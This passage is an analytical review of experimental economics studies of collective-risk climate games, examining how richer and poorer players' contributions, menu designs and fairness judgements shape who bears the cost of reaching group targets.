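Vicens and colleagues see the high contributions of the poorest players as a sign of their vulnerability. They suggest that people may take it for granted that the disadvantaged will make sacrifices, and that richer people may be less inclined to contribute when the poorest face the worst consequences.

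Everyone in the game had the same 90 per cent chance of losing their remaining money if the group failed, and richer players usually had more to lose, so the poorest did not face worse consequences. Players might have been thinking of the real climate, in which poor people are often at greater risk. Testing this would have required some groups to play the same game without the climate story, but every group played with it.

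Vicens and colleagues also link the sacrifices of poorer players to education, because less educated people gave more in the equal groups, where everyone started with the same amount. In the unequal groups, endowments were assigned at random, so there is no reason to expect that the players with €20 had less schooling than those with €60.

The poorest players gained the least from the group's success. On average, players with €20 took home €3.90 more than they could have expected if nobody had contributed, while players with €60 took home €26 more.

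The claim that the rich were selfish rests largely on the clusters. Vicens and colleagues write that about 80 per cent of the richest players behaved selfishly, which matches the 22 out of 27 in the greedy cluster. But the players with €60 gave, on average, only €2 less than half of their endowments. That is 20 cents a round below the €3 that would make exactly half. The average has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of 12 cents a round, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

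The poorest players were much further than the richest from giving half of their endowment. They gave about €1.40 a round (standard error €0.11), when €1 would have been enough. About 21 of the 25 points in the contribution gap come from the poorest giving more than half, and fewer than four from the richest giving less than half. The richest look less generous when compared with the 55 per cent that their groups gave overall. They were 8 points below that average, and the poorest were about 17 points above it.

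The rich probably did not rely on the extra money from the poor, either. Together, the players with €20 and €30 gave about €9 more than half of their endowments, while the average group exceeded its target by €11. If these two players had given only half and the others had paid the same, the average group would still have reached its target, with €122. Some groups might have failed, however, and nobody could know in the early rounds how much the others would eventually pay. A poor player who paid early may just have wanted to make sure that the group succeeded.

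Players took an average of eight seconds to decide in each round, or 82 seconds in total. Vicens and colleagues acknowledge that such a short game cannot show what would happen over a longer period. Poorer players might eventually refuse to keep giving a larger share, and the experiment does not show whether richer players would then make up the difference.

The sample also limits how far the results generalize. Visitors to a games festival who agree to play a game about the climate may be more cooperative than most people, and the gap between rich and poor players could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

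The project's web page, *The Climate Game* (2015), lists two repeats of the experiment later that month, with 60 and 42 participants. In their article on the software, Vicens and colleagues report how long the players in these repeats took to decide, but not how much they gave. They have published the data from each round of the festival experiment, so other researchers can check those contributions and try different ways of sorting the players.

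## How contribution caps and fixed menus affect the shares

In the Barcelona and Warwick experiments, rich and poor players chose from the same short menu of payments, which went up to €4 a round in Barcelona and £1.50 in Warwick. A shared menu could create a gap in the shares players give even if no player wanted one. It limits the share that richer players can give, and its middle payment is a larger share of a small endowment than of a large one.

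The table compares the average shares players gave with three shares calculated from the rules: the largest a player could give, the share from choosing the middle payment in all ten rounds, and the share under the equal-share rule.

| Player | Most the rules allow | Middle payment every round | Average given | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, €20 | 100% | 100% | 71% | 50% |
| Barcelona, €30 | 100% | 67% | 67% | 50% |
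| Barcelona, €40 | 100% | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| Barcelona, €50 | 80% | 40% | 53% | 50% |
| Barcelona, €60 | 67% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Warwick, £10 | 100% | 75% | 62% | 50% |
| Warwick, £20 | 75% | 37.5% | 48% | 50% |

In both experiments, the poorest and richest players gave shares between the middle-payment figure and the equal share. Barcelona players with €40 and €50 gave more than both, because their groups raised more than the target.

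### The cap on what richer players could give

A contribution cap most affects unusually generous players. Suppose some players would give 90 per cent of any endowment. With €20 they would give €18, but with €60 a €40 cap would stop them from giving the full €54. The average share would be lower among the rich, even though rich and poor were equally generous.

The cap still allowed everyone to give an equal share. Giving half of €60 takes €3 a round, and giving half of £20 takes £1 a round, both below the maximum. The richest Barcelona players gave €28 on average, €12 less than they could have. Only 11 players of any endowment gave the maximum, so the cap can't have held back many of the richest.

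In Barcelona, the cap allowed players with €20, €30 and €40 to give everything they had, yet more than two thirds of the fall in the average share occurred between €20 and €40.

In Warwick, the cap also affected the evidence on fairness. Before the game, Malthouse and colleagues asked participants how much a richer player ought to give in total. They excluded 12 answers above £15 because the rules did not allow contributions that large. This removed the participants who expected the most from richer players.

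The 75p steps also made a small difference. The closest a Warwick group could come to equal shares was £5.25 from each poorer player and £9.75 from each richer one, which leaves a contribution gap of just under 4 percentage points. Malthouse and colleagues observed a gap of 15 points.

### Paying the middle amount every round

If every player paid the middle amount in all ten rounds (€2 in Barcelona, £0.75 in Warwick), the group would raise exactly its target. This is an easy way to succeed, but the poorest players would give a larger share of their endowment than the richest, by 67 percentage points in Barcelona and 37.5 in Warwick.

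The observed gaps, about 25 and 15 points, are much smaller. A mixture of middle payments and equal shares could produce them if middle payments made up a little under 40 per cent of the mixture in both experiments.

Careless play would also lead poorer players to give a larger share. Someone who picks at random from €0, €2 and €4 contributes €2 a round on average, whether they started with €20 or €60 (although a player with €20 might run out before the end). Malthouse and colleagues required participants to answer three comprehension questions correctly before playing, which makes confusion less likely but doesn't guarantee attention in every round.

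Always paying the middle amount also gives the same total as following the equal-amount rule, so a €20 total doesn't show why a player gave it. The player might believe that everyone should pay the same, might have chosen the middle option out of habit, or might have chosen at random. Malthouse and colleagues offered only three options mainly so that participants could quickly estimate what others had paid, but having so few options may also have made it easier to settle on equal amounts.

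### How fast contributions rise with the endowment

Percentage gaps are hard to compare between experiments in which the rich have three times, twice or one and a half times as much as the poor. Elasticity, which measures how strongly one quantity responds to another in percentage terms, allows for this difference. For two types of player, it is

ln(richer player's contribution ÷ poorer player's contribution) ÷ ln(richer player's endowment ÷ poorer player's endowment),

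where ln is the natural logarithm. An elasticity of 0 means that rich and poor give the same amount of money, and an elasticity of 1 means that they give the same share. If it is between 0 and 1, the rich give more money but a smaller share.

The elasticities here are calculated from published averages. In Barcelona, tripling the endowment from €20 to €60 raises the average contribution from about €14 to €28, an elasticity of about 0.62. In Warwick, doubling the endowment raises it from £6.23 to £9.52, an elasticity of 0.61. The two figures may be this close partly by luck, since chance variation between players alone could put the Barcelona figure anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.78. That range is still well away from both 0, which would mean equal amounts, and 1, which would mean equal shares.

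In Barcelona, the elasticity is 0.60 between endowments of €20 and €40, where everyone could give everything, and 0.66 between €40 and €60, where the cap begins to limit the share a player can give. It should be lower in the upper range if the cap were the main reason that richer players gave smaller shares.

### The two menus in Barcelona

Vicens and colleagues let half of their groups pay €1 or €3 as well as €0, €2 and €4. With the longer menu, a player with €20 can give half by paying €1 every round, and a player with €60 can give half by paying €3. With the shorter menu, the poorer player would have to alternate between €0 and €2, and the richer one between €2 and €4. If having to alternate led people to settle for €2, the longer menu should have brought the shares of poorer and richer players closer together.

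In the supplement to the earlier version of their paper, Vicens and colleagues report that players with the same endowment kept similar proportions of it under both menus. They call the difference not significant but print "p < 0.05", which normally indicates a significant difference and is probably a mistake.

They also report that the longer menu significantly widened the gap between the average contributions of players with €50 or €60 and those with €20 or €30. The gap opened in the first five rounds and kept growing. Their wording leaves it unclear how the shares changed. If richer players contributed more money and poorer ones less, the shares moved closer together. But the comparison uses the money players had left, and a wider gap in that amount could mean the shares moved further apart.

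Only about 13 players with €20 and 13 with €60 used each menu, which is a small sample for such a test. Judging by the published standard errors, the longer menu would have had to change the average share by about 22 percentage points among the poorest players, or about 8 among the richest, to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Both menus had the same maximum (€4) and middle payment (€2), so comparing them cannot show how the maximum or the middle payment affects the shares.

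### Menus that grow with the endowment

A better test lets richer players contribute more per round. Waichman and colleagues let each player contribute up to a tenth of their own endowment in every round. The maximum was €4.80 for players with €48 and €3.20 for players with €32, so everyone could give their whole endowment over the ten rounds. Players who contribute half of their maximum every round therefore give equal shares of their endowments, rather than the equal amounts they would give under a fixed menu.

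Of the 21 groups with unequal endowments and equal loss rates, 12 reached the target. In these 12, the richer players supplied 61 per cent of the money on average, compared with 60 per cent if everyone had given the same share of their endowment. Each richer player gave about 52 per cent of their endowment and each poorer player about 50 per cent, an elasticity of 1.1. At the elasticity of about 0.6 found in Barcelona and Warwick, the richer players would have supplied only 56 per cent of the money. They actually supplied at least 59 per cent in 11 of the 12 groups.

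These figures leave out the nine groups that failed. In those groups, richer players paid less in the first round than they did in successful groups, while poorer players paid about the same, so an average over all 21 groups might show the rich giving relatively less. But the gap also appears among successful groups in the Barcelona and Warwick experiments. Every Barcelona group succeeded, and the elasticity in the successful Warwick groups was about 0.54.

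Self-interest may not fully explain the equal shares. Half from each player is the only division that keeps everyone within their self-interest limit in this design, but that is also essentially true in Warwick, where players did not give equal shares.

Waichman and colleagues also ran a version in which self-interest favoured a different division. If a group missed the target, there was a two-in-three chance that richer players would lose 60 per cent of their remaining money and poorer players 90 per cent. The self-interest limit, here the chance of loss times the fraction lost times the endowment, was €19.20 for both, or 40 per cent of the richer player's endowment and 60 per cent of the poorer player's. Yet in the 13 of 22 groups that reached the target, richer players again supplied 60 per cent of the money, so richer and poorer players gave equal shares of their endowments.

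In a further version, everyone had €40 and the same menu, but some players stood to lose more than others. If players had acted out of self-interest, those with more to lose would have supplied 60 per cent of the target. In successful groups they supplied 52 per cent.

In all three versions, successful groups divided the cost roughly in proportion to the most that each player could pay. Players may have judged their payments against the menu or, just as easily, against their endowments, because the maximum was always a tenth of the endowment.

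First-round choices suggest that the middle of the menu is not especially attractive in itself. When everyone had €40 and faced the same loss, half of the players began by paying €2, which was half of the maximum. When endowments differed but loss rates did not, only 27 per cent began with half of their own maximum, which was €1.60 or €2.40. Another 12 per cent paid €2, and 12 per cent paid the amount that would lead to equal payoffs. In the equal groups, €2 was probably popular largely because it was the obvious fair division, and perhaps partly because it is a round number. The middle may stand out more on a menu with only three options, like the one in Warwick.

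Brown and Kroll (2017), in *Avoiding an uncertain catastrophe*, also scaled their menus. Three players had $50 and could pay $0, $2, $3 or $5 a round, and three had $30 and could pay $0, $1, $2 or $3. Players could follow the equal-amount rule by paying $2 every round, or the equal-payoff rule if the rich paid $3 and the poor $1. Equal shares took slightly more effort, because the rich had to alternate between $2 and $3 and the poor between $1 and $2, but random choices would also produce equal shares on average.

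Brown and Kroll conclude that inequality need not lower contributions. Waichman and colleagues report that in Brown and Kroll's version with a known target and a fixed 50 per cent risk, 70 per cent of unequal groups and 60 per cent of equal groups succeeded. With about ten groups of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance, and success rates do not show what share the rich and poor each contributed.

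Waichman and colleagues found equal shares, as one would expect if a fixed menu causes much of the gap in Barcelona and Warwick. But the experiments differ in other ways, including how unequal the players were and whether they were students in a laboratory, visitors to a festival or volunteers online. A direct test would randomly assign fixed and scaled menus to otherwise similar groups.

Menus cannot fully explain the gap in shares, because Suchon and Théroude also found it in standard linear public goods games. Players in those games may give any part of their endowment, so no cap limits what the rich can give, and the middle of the range is half of the endowment for everyone.

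## Fairness judgements and who fills the shortfall

Poorer players might give a larger share of their money because people think they should. The Warwick experiment offers a way to check this, because Malthouse and colleagues asked all 240 participants before the game what they considered fair.

By then, participants knew how much money they had and, except in the uncertain groups, what had decided it. They had also correctly answered that players would need to give £7.50 each on average for the group to reach its £30 target. The researchers then asked what a fair total contribution would be from a player with £20 and from a player with £10.

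### Fair contributions that add up to too little

On average, participants thought it fair for a richer player to give £7.50 and a poorer player £4.04, or 37.5 and 40.4 per cent of their endowments. Two richer and two poorer players giving these amounts would raise about £23 and miss the target by £7.

In the game itself, both types of player gave more than this. Richer players gave 47.6 per cent of their endowments and poorer players 62.3 per cent. (The university's press release on the experiment by Malthouse and colleagues gives 37.5 and 40.4 per cent as the actual contributions, which is a mistake.)

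Participants thought poorer players should give a larger share, but only by about 3 percentage points. The actual gap was 15 points, so these judgements could account for only about a fifth of it.

Half of the participants named amounts that would bring the group to exactly £30. About 42 per cent named too little, and 8 per cent named more than the group needed. Since the overall average was only £23, the people who named too little must have thought, on average, that a group total of £14 or less was fair, even though they had just shown they understood that the target was more than twice that.

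Some Warwick participants may have misread the question. In *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster* (2025), a later experiment by Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, everyone received £10, but two players in each group faced a 50 per cent chance of loss and the other two a 90 per cent chance. Asked about fair contributions, 13 of the 164 participants gave two answers below £1. The researchers excluded these answers because the participants had probably named an amount per round. In Warwick, they excluded only answers that were higher than the rules allowed. If 8 per cent of the Warwick participants also named an amount per round, such as 75p, excluding them would raise the fair total to about £25, which is still not enough.

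In the 34-country experiment, however, the contributions that participants considered fair would have been enough to reach the target. Malthouse and colleagues report average fair contributions that add up to 167 units per group, and the target was 160. Actual contributions added up to only 139.

| Experiment | Average share needed | Thought fair for the rich | Thought fair for the poor | Given by the rich | Given by the poor |
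|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick | 50% | 37.5% | 40.4% | 47.6% | 62.3% |
| 34 countries | 40% | 42.7% | 40.3% | 31.3% | 39.8% |

The students in the 34 countries thought that richer players should give a slightly larger share than poorer ones, but richer players gave a smaller one. Poorer players gave almost exactly what participants considered fair, while richer players gave 11 points less, perhaps because so many of them spent money on private protection. Average views about fairness therefore do not explain the contribution gap in either experiment, and in the larger one, acting on those views would have produced a gap in the opposite direction.

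Players' individual views of what is fair do not predict their contributions well either. In the experiment with unequal risks, Malthouse and colleagues checked whether players who named a higher fair amount for their own type went on to contribute more. They found no sign of this among players at lower risk. Among those at higher risk, each extra £1 that a player considered fair was associated with about 24p more in contributions, but this could be due to chance.

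### Self-serving principles

People with the same endowment did not all agree on what was fair. Malthouse and colleagues sorted the Warwick participants by whether, in their two answers, they wanted richer players to give a larger share, poorer players to give a larger share, or both to give the same share.

| Participants | Rich should give a larger share | Equal shares | Poor should give a larger share |
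|---|---|---|---|
| With £20 | 7% | 61% | 32% |
| With £10 | 23% | 62% | 15% |

About six in ten of both the richer and the poorer participants favoured equal shares. The others tended to prefer whatever would cost them less, which Malthouse and colleagues interpret as self-serving bias. But 15 per cent of the poorer participants thought that players like them should give the larger share. Some of these may have wanted everyone to pay the same amount, which is a larger share of a small endowment.

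This bias hardly affected the amounts people named. Richer and poorer participants did not differ significantly in how much they thought either a richer or a poorer player should give.

The experiment with unequal risks gave a similarly weak result. Participants thought it fair for their own type to give £5.26 and for the other type to give £5.57. This difference is significant by the standard test (p = 0.035), but a second test, which compares the evidence for a difference with the evidence for no difference, slightly favours no difference.

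### Contributions in failing and successful groups

In Warwick, 48 of the 60 groups reached the target. The table shows the published shares, converted into pounds, alongside the amounts participants had considered fair.

| | Thought fair | Given in failing groups | Given in successful groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each richer player | £7.50 (37.5%) | £8.12 (40.6%) | £9.88 (49.4%) |
| Each poorer player | £4.04 (40.4%) | £4.00 (40.0%) | £6.78 (67.8%) |
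| Whole group | £23.08 | £24.24 | £33.32 |

Failing groups gave only slightly more than the amount people thought fair, and their poorer players gave almost exactly that amount. Poorer players gave a share 28 percentage points higher in successful groups than in failing ones, while richer players gave a share 9 points higher.

In successful groups, poorer players kept about £3.20 each, less than the £5 they could have expected if nobody had contributed, so they gave well over what self-interest would justify. Richer players kept about £10.10 each, just above the £10 they could have expected.

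The total of £33.32 may be too high. Malthouse and colleagues left out rounds played after a group reached its target, and the published shares may be averages per round, scaled up to ten rounds. But even if successful groups raised only the £30 they needed, in the same proportions, a poorer player would have kept £3.90 and a richer player £11.10.

Poorer players may have paid this much for reasons other than generosity. Someone who dislikes risk might prefer a certain £3.20 to an even chance of £10. Under constant relative risk aversion, this preference requires an *r* of about 0.4, which is fairly moderate. A player could also have passed the £5 limit gradually, making each late payment to protect the money that was left. A poorer player who had paid £4 in a failing group could expect only £3 on average, so success was slightly better than contributing and failing.

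Inequality between players, measured by the Gini coefficient, rose from 0.17 at the start to an average of 0.30 in successful groups. In failing groups it rose only to 0.20 before the draw that decided who would lose their money. Rich and poor players in the failing groups gave almost the same share of their endowments on average. The coefficient doesn't change when everyone gives the same share, so the small rise must come mostly from differences in giving between players who started with equal amounts.

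### Whether poorer players made the difference

Malthouse and colleagues conclude that poorer players had a disproportionate influence on whether groups succeeded. Part of their evidence is that the poorer players' share differed more between failing and successful groups than the richer players' share did (p = 0.003).

When researchers sort groups by success, they are sorting them by total contributions. Players in the successful groups will therefore have given more on average, even if each player decided how much to give without regard to the others.

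Measuring contributions as shares of endowment also makes the poorer players' part look larger. An extra £1 is 10 per cent of a poorer player's endowment and 5 per cent of a richer player's, so if both types had given the same additional sum in successful groups, the poorer players' share would have risen by twice as many percentage points as the richer players'.

The contrast is less striking in money. Each poorer player gave £2.78 more in successful groups than in failing ones, and each richer player gave £1.76 more. The poorer players supplied about 60 per cent of the difference between the two kinds of group, or nearly three quarters if successful groups raised only £30. But only 12 groups failed, and the published tests imply enough variation between players that chance alone could easily produce a difference of about £1 between the two increases.

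Richer and poorer players gave similar amounts of money beyond what participants had considered fair. In successful groups, each richer player gave £2.38 more than the fair amount and each poorer player gave £2.74 more. The poorer players made up a little over half of the shortfall, although they had only a third of the money.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Poorer players may have rescued some groups by paying more, but players in a group that had fallen far behind may have stopped paying because they expected it to fail. Researchers could separate these explanations by grouping people with computer players whose contributions follow a fixed schedule. They could then vary what the poorer computer players give and see how often the groups succeed.

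Warwick players saw only the total in the fund, so a poorer player could tell that the group was behind but not whether the richer players were giving a smaller share. Poorer players also gave a larger share in Barcelona, where everyone could see every payment, so hiding individual contributions is not necessary for the gap to appear.

### Earned and lucky endowments

In the experiment by Malthouse and colleagues, players in the merit, luck and uncertain groups had similar views about fair contributions and paid similar amounts. The researchers had instead expected richer players to give a smaller share if they had earned their £20 than if they had won it in a lottery. They had also expected participants to ask more of the poor when a test had decided who was poor.

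The hypothesis that the cause of wealth made no difference fit the contributions of both richer and poorer players nearly ten times better than the hypothesis that it did. The published test statistic for poorer players, 3.55, is probably a misprint for 0.355, which matches the reported p-value of 0.702. A statistic of 3.55 would indicate a significant difference.

With only 40 richer and 40 poorer players in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about £1 per player. The 34-country experiment had roughly 2,500 players in each condition and again found no effect on contributions. *On a mechanism that improves efficiency and reduces inequality* (Falvey, Lane and Luckraz, 2022) also cites two earlier studies, Clark (2002) and Cherry, Kroll and Shogren (2005), in which people contributed about the same whether they had earned their endowments or received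 them as a windfall.

The students' views about fair contributions in the 34 countries depended on how players had become rich or poor, but their play did not. Malthouse and colleagues suggest that once the game began, people paid less attention to their ideas of fairness and more to what other group members did.

In Warwick, 18 of the 20 groups that did not know the cause of their wealth reached the target, compared with 15 of 20 in each of the other two conditions. Malthouse and colleagues point out that players in these uncertain groups gave more in the first round, averaging 98p, compared with 88p in the merit groups and 78p in the luck groups. The richer players in the uncertain groups were also more willing to pay extra when their group fell behind the necessary £3 a round.

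The researchers suggest that people may accept either merit or luck as a reason for inequality, but not an unknown mixture of the two. However, a difference of three groups in 20 could easily be due to chance, and the pattern did not recur in the larger experiment. There, 59.5 per cent of uncertain groups reached the target, slightly below the 60.8 per cent of merit groups and 63.6 per cent of luck groups.

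The cause of inequality did seem to matter when players had equal endowments but unequal risks. Malthouse and colleagues found that 16 of 21 groups succeeded when a lottery decided who faced the higher risk, but only 8 of 20 when a test decided it. Players in the lottery groups gave more from the first round. Both kinds of group gave almost the same answers about what contributions were fair, so different ideas of fairness do not explain why the lottery groups gave more.

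Malthouse and colleagues think that people are used to feeling responsible for their wealth, even when it comes from luck, but less so for the risks they face. The two sets of results fit this explanation, but the evidence on risk comes from only 41 groups. Some players were also mistaken about what had decided their position. When asked after the game, 18 of the 63 people in the lottery groups who gave a valid answer did not say that it was chance.

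### Amounts for the rich, shares for the poor

Even if the cause of wealth has little effect, having more or less than others may change which kind of fairness people care about. Hariskos, Neitzel and Sääksvuori studied this in *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* (2023), with 192 participants, mostly students, in Hamburg. In each group of four, the two who did best at encoding words became rich and the other two poor. The groups then played a linear public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, either the two rich or the two poor players contributed first, and the other two saw those contributions before choosing their own.

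Another 100 people read the instructions without playing and said what they thought would be fair. They mostly favoured equal shares, with rich and poor each giving about half of their endowments.

At least when inequality was mild, with endowments of 25 and 15 units, rich players who went second tended to match the amount the poor had given, while poor players who went second tended to match the share of their endowment the rich had given. On average, the rich gave 8.6 units after the poor had given 7.6, although matching the poor players' share would have taken 12.7. The poor gave 8.1 units after the rich had given 11.7, not far above the 7.0 that would have matched the rich players' share.

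Hariskos and colleagues regard this as self-serving fairness, because each type of player followed the rule that was cheaper for them. It is hard to tell from such choices whether players believed in their rule or just wanted to pay less without appearing mean.

With endowments of 30 and 10 units, the split between the two types disappeared. Poor players who went second now gave 3.8 units after the rich had given 5.8, twice the 1.9 units that would have matched the share of endowment the rich gave. Yet the contribution gap was wider, at about 19 percentage points compared with 12 under mild inequality. A large gap can therefore arise without a clear conflict between the two rules.

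Falvey and colleagues studied fairness in a game where players could not save money by choosing whichever fairness rule suited them. They put students at two Chinese universities into groups of three, with endowments of 12, 8 and 4 units or of 14, 8 and 2. The researchers multiplied the contributions by a fixed number, and each player then divided a third of the proceeds between the other two players, so this decision did not affect the player's own earnings in that round.

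Falvey and colleagues estimated how much weight players gave to the amount each person contributed and how much they gave to the share of that person's endowment it represented when deciding rewards. For example, if one person contributed 4 units out of 8 and another contributed 6 out of 12, a player who cares only about amounts will give the first person 40 per cent of the money, while a player who cares only about shares will give each of them half.

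| Position of the player dividing the money | Weight on amounts | Weight on shares |
|---|---|---|
| Richest | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Poorest | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The poorest players rewarded others almost entirely for the share they had given, while the richest paid slightly more attention to amounts. The computer formed new groups and reassigned the endowments at random each round, so the same people used different standards when rich and when poor.

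The richest player in a group always divided money between the middle and the poorest player, while the poorest always divided it between the middle and the richest. Part of the difference in the weights may come from the fact that they were judging different people.

If players in a collective-risk dilemma also followed the rule that suited their position, poorer players would give a larger share of their endowments, but the group would miss its target. In Warwick, if the two richer players each gave an equal part of the £30 target (£7.50) and the two poorer players each gave half of their endowment (£5), the group would raise £25. The poorer players' share would be 12.5 percentage points higher than the richer players', close to the 15-point gap that Malthouse and colleagues observed. In Barcelona, if the players with €20 and €30 gave half and the others gave €20 each, the group would raise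 €105 of the €120 target, with a gap of 17 points between the poorest and the richest.

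## When richer players carry more of the burden

If rich and poor players each follow the rule that costs them less, the group falls short and somebody has to pay more. In successful Warwick groups, poorer players covered more than half of the shortfall. In Magdeburg, rich players covered most of it, and they also gave a larger share of their available money than poor players did.

Researchers have since looked at what else might shift the burden, including an early deadline and differences in how much players stand to lose.

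### Pledges in Magdeburg

Tavoni and colleagues recruited 240 students at the University of Magdeburg in May 2010 and divided them into 40 groups of six. After the forced rounds, half of the groups were equal and half were unequal. In the unequal groups, each rich player had €40 left and each poor player had €28. Every group then had seven free rounds to raise the remaining €84, in payments of €0, €2 or €4.

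Half of the equal groups and half of the unequal ones could also make non-binding pledges. After round 3, each player announced how much they planned to give in the remaining seven rounds, and the screen showed what each player's total would be if they kept their pledge. After round 7, players made new pledges for the last three rounds.

| Version | Successful groups | Average raised by failing groups |
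|---|---|---|
| Equal, no pledges | 5 of 10 | €70.00 |
| Equal, with pledges | 7 of 10 | €62.70 |
| Unequal, no pledges | 2 of 10 | €95.50 |
| Unequal, with pledges | 6 of 10 | €88.00 |

Tavoni and colleagues conclude that inequality makes success less likely and that communication greatly improves a group's chances. The evidence for both claims is thin, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Without pledges, five equal groups succeeded, compared with two unequal groups. If inequality made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the expected direction about one time in six. Among unequal groups, six succeeded with pledges and two without. If pledges made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the expected direction about one time in 12.

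The unequal groups that failed had usually raised more money than the equal groups that failed. Six of the eight failing equal groups raised €70 or less, compared with two of the 12 failing unequal groups. Tavoni and colleagues infer that inequality made it harder for players to coordinate but did not make them less willing to pay.

Players mostly gave what they had pledged. Unequal groups pledged an average of €71 for the seven free rounds and gave €72. The pledged amount was less than the €84 they needed, so many groups must have seen a shortfall on the screen before anyone had made a free payment.

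A player whose contributions differed from their first pledge by €10 was about 40 percentage points less likely to be in a successful group. Broken pledges may have caused some groups to fail, but players also had good reason to abandon their pledges once their group could no longer reach the target.

### Counting the forced payments

In the eight unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor players each contributed about €20 over the whole game, including the forced payments, and so finished with about €20 each. Inequality between them almost disappeared, whereas it grew in Barcelona and in successful Warwick groups.

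The table shows what players gave on average in the free rounds, and two ways of turning that into a share.

| Players | Given in free rounds | Share of money held in round 4 | Share of original €40, with forced payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, successful groups | €20.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Poor, successful groups | €8.00 | 29% | 50% |
| Rich, failing groups | €12.83 | 32% | 32% |
| Poor, failing groups | €6.17 | 22% | 45% |

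In the free rounds alone, the rich gave a larger share than the poor, by about 21 percentage points in successful groups and 10 in failing ones. When the forced payments are included, rich and poor gave equal shares in successful groups, and the poor gave 13 points more in failing ones. Across all 20 unequal groups, the rich gave about 15 points more in the free rounds, but the poor gave about 8 points more when the forced payments are included.

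The first count is the right one for studying self-interest, because nobody could recover the forced payments. It also allows a comparison with Barcelona, where the same menu of €0, €2 and €4 may have contributed to the gap. If every Magdeburg player had paid €2 in all seven free rounds, the fund would have reached exactly €120, with rich players spending 35 per cent of their money and poor players 50 per cent. Players moved far from this easy solution, and the rich paid more than it required. A fixed menu therefore does not always lead the poor to give a larger share.

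The second count matters if players are judging fairness. Players had not chosen these payments (€12 for the poor and nothing for the rich), but the game encouraged them to treat the sums as their own contributions by including them in each player's running total on the screen. Players also read in the instructions that the group would succeed if everyone paid an average of €2 a round, and they had to work out in a test question that this came to €20 each over ten rounds.

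Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel did this deliberately. In *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate*, an earlier version of the paper, they explain that they expected the rich to feel responsible because their wealth came from past free riding. They had in mind countries that grew rich while emitting large amounts of carbon dioxide.

Giving €20 was not necessarily a sacrifice for rich players, because it was exactly their self-interest limit and most players would probably have preferred a certain €20 to an even chance of keeping €40. When Tavoni and colleagues asked all 240 students whether they would give up €20 to avoid a 50 per cent chance of losing €40, 69 per cent said yes and 9 per cent said no.

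### Early payments by the rich

Rich players accounted for about 80 per cent of the difference in contributions between successful and failing groups. Each rich player gave about €7 more in successful groups than in failing ones, and each poor player gave less than €2 more.

This difference appeared as soon as players could choose. In round 4, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that went on to fail. By the end of round 6, their average totals were €9.83 and €6.67. A rich player needed to average about €2.86 a round to reach €20, so those in successful groups were slightly ahead of this pace and those in failing groups were well behind.

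Tavoni and colleagues see the early payments as decisive signals that the rich were willing to redistribute. The timing gives this some support. In round 4, nobody had yet seen the others choose a payment, so the rich in failing groups could not have been reacting to stinginess by the poor (although in half of the groups they had seen pledges). But early payments also help a group by adding money to the fund. By round 6, the three rich players in a successful group had together paid about €9.50 more than those in a failing group, over a third of the final €27 gap between the two kinds of group. And people who give a lot in round 4 may give a lot in every round, whether or not anyone responds.

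Tavoni and colleagues also report "unambiguous evidence" that the poor will not compensate for the inaction of the rich. The evidence seems less clear in the groups that kept trying but still failed, apparently six of the 12. Their poor players contributed an average of €21 over the whole game, slightly more than an equal share of the target, while their rich players contributed €16. These groups missed the target by about €9.

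The poor could have closed that gap by paying another €3 each. They would each have kept about €16, more than the €14 they could have expected if nobody had made a free payment. But the rich would have kept €24 each, and some of the poor may have refused to pay more because they thought this was unfair. Others may have expected somebody else to pay in the last round.

### Who should pay more

After the game, Tavoni and colleagues asked players in the unequal groups whether those who had €40 in round 4 should pay more in the free rounds than the others. Ninety per cent of the poor players agreed, compared with 62 per cent of the rich.

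The researchers also asked what each type of player should pay per round. Players in the equal groups answered the same question about an imaginary unequal group, and their answers give a rough idea of what people thought when they were neither rich nor poor. The figures given here for the equal groups come from subtracting the unequal groups' answers from the published totals.

| Answer | Poor players | Rich players | Players in equal groups |
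|---|---|---|---|
| The rich should pay €3 | 95% | 72% | 75% |
| The poor should pay €2 | 23% | 42% | 38% |

Tavoni and colleagues describe the difference between rich and poor players' answers as self-serving bias. Players in equal groups answered much as the rich did, so any bias may have been mostly among the poor.

Most players favoured €3 for the rich, and among all 240 players the most common answer for the poor was €1. These payments would add exactly €84 over seven rounds and leave the two types with nearly equal totals. If the rich paid only €2 and the poor still paid €1, the fund would end at €99. Failing groups averaged close to that, at €93, with rich players paying about €1.80 a round and poor players about €0.90.

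In successful groups, 75 per cent of rich players agreed that the rich should pay more, compared with 53 per cent in groups that failed. This is weak evidence that beliefs about fairness caused success. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071 in a one-sided test), and players answered after they knew how their group had done. Someone who had just paid €20 and succeeded might find it easier to say that the rich should pay more.

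### A deadline halfway through the game

In 2011 Milinski, Röhl and Marotzke published another version of the game, in which some groups had to raise half of the money by the halfway point. They gave each player two sums. Players could contribute only from the first, and always kept whatever they did not contribute. They could not spend the second, which stood for property such as a house, but had a 90 per cent chance of losing it if the group missed its €120 target. Rich players received €40 to spend and €60 in property, and poor players received half as much of each.

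The researchers formed 57 groups of six, some with only rich players, some with only poor players and some with three of each. Each player could contribute €0, €2 or €4 a round. Six poor players had €120 between them, so their group could succeed only if they all gave everything.

Paying was still in their interest. The self-interest limit in this game is 90 per cent of a player's property, or €54 for the rich and €27 for the poor, which is more than either could spend. In a mixed group, equal contributions would have taken all of the poor players' spending money but only half of the rich players'.

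Without the deadline, all eight rich groups succeeded, none of the eight poor groups did, and about 60 per cent of the 12 mixed groups did. Both rich and poor players gave about as much in mixed groups as they did among themselves.

In the other groups, players had to raise €60 by the end of round 5. If they missed this intermediate target, each of the last five rounds carried a 20 per cent chance of an event that took 10 per cent of everything they had. On average, one such event would occur, costing a rich player roughly €8 or €9 and a poor player about half as much.

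Almost all the mixed groups met the deadline. The poor again gave about as much as they did in all-poor groups, but the rich now gave more in mixed groups than in all-rich groups, both by round 5 (p = 0.027) and over the whole game (p = 0.003). *Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets* (2014) describes this as rich players making up for the missing contributions of the poor.

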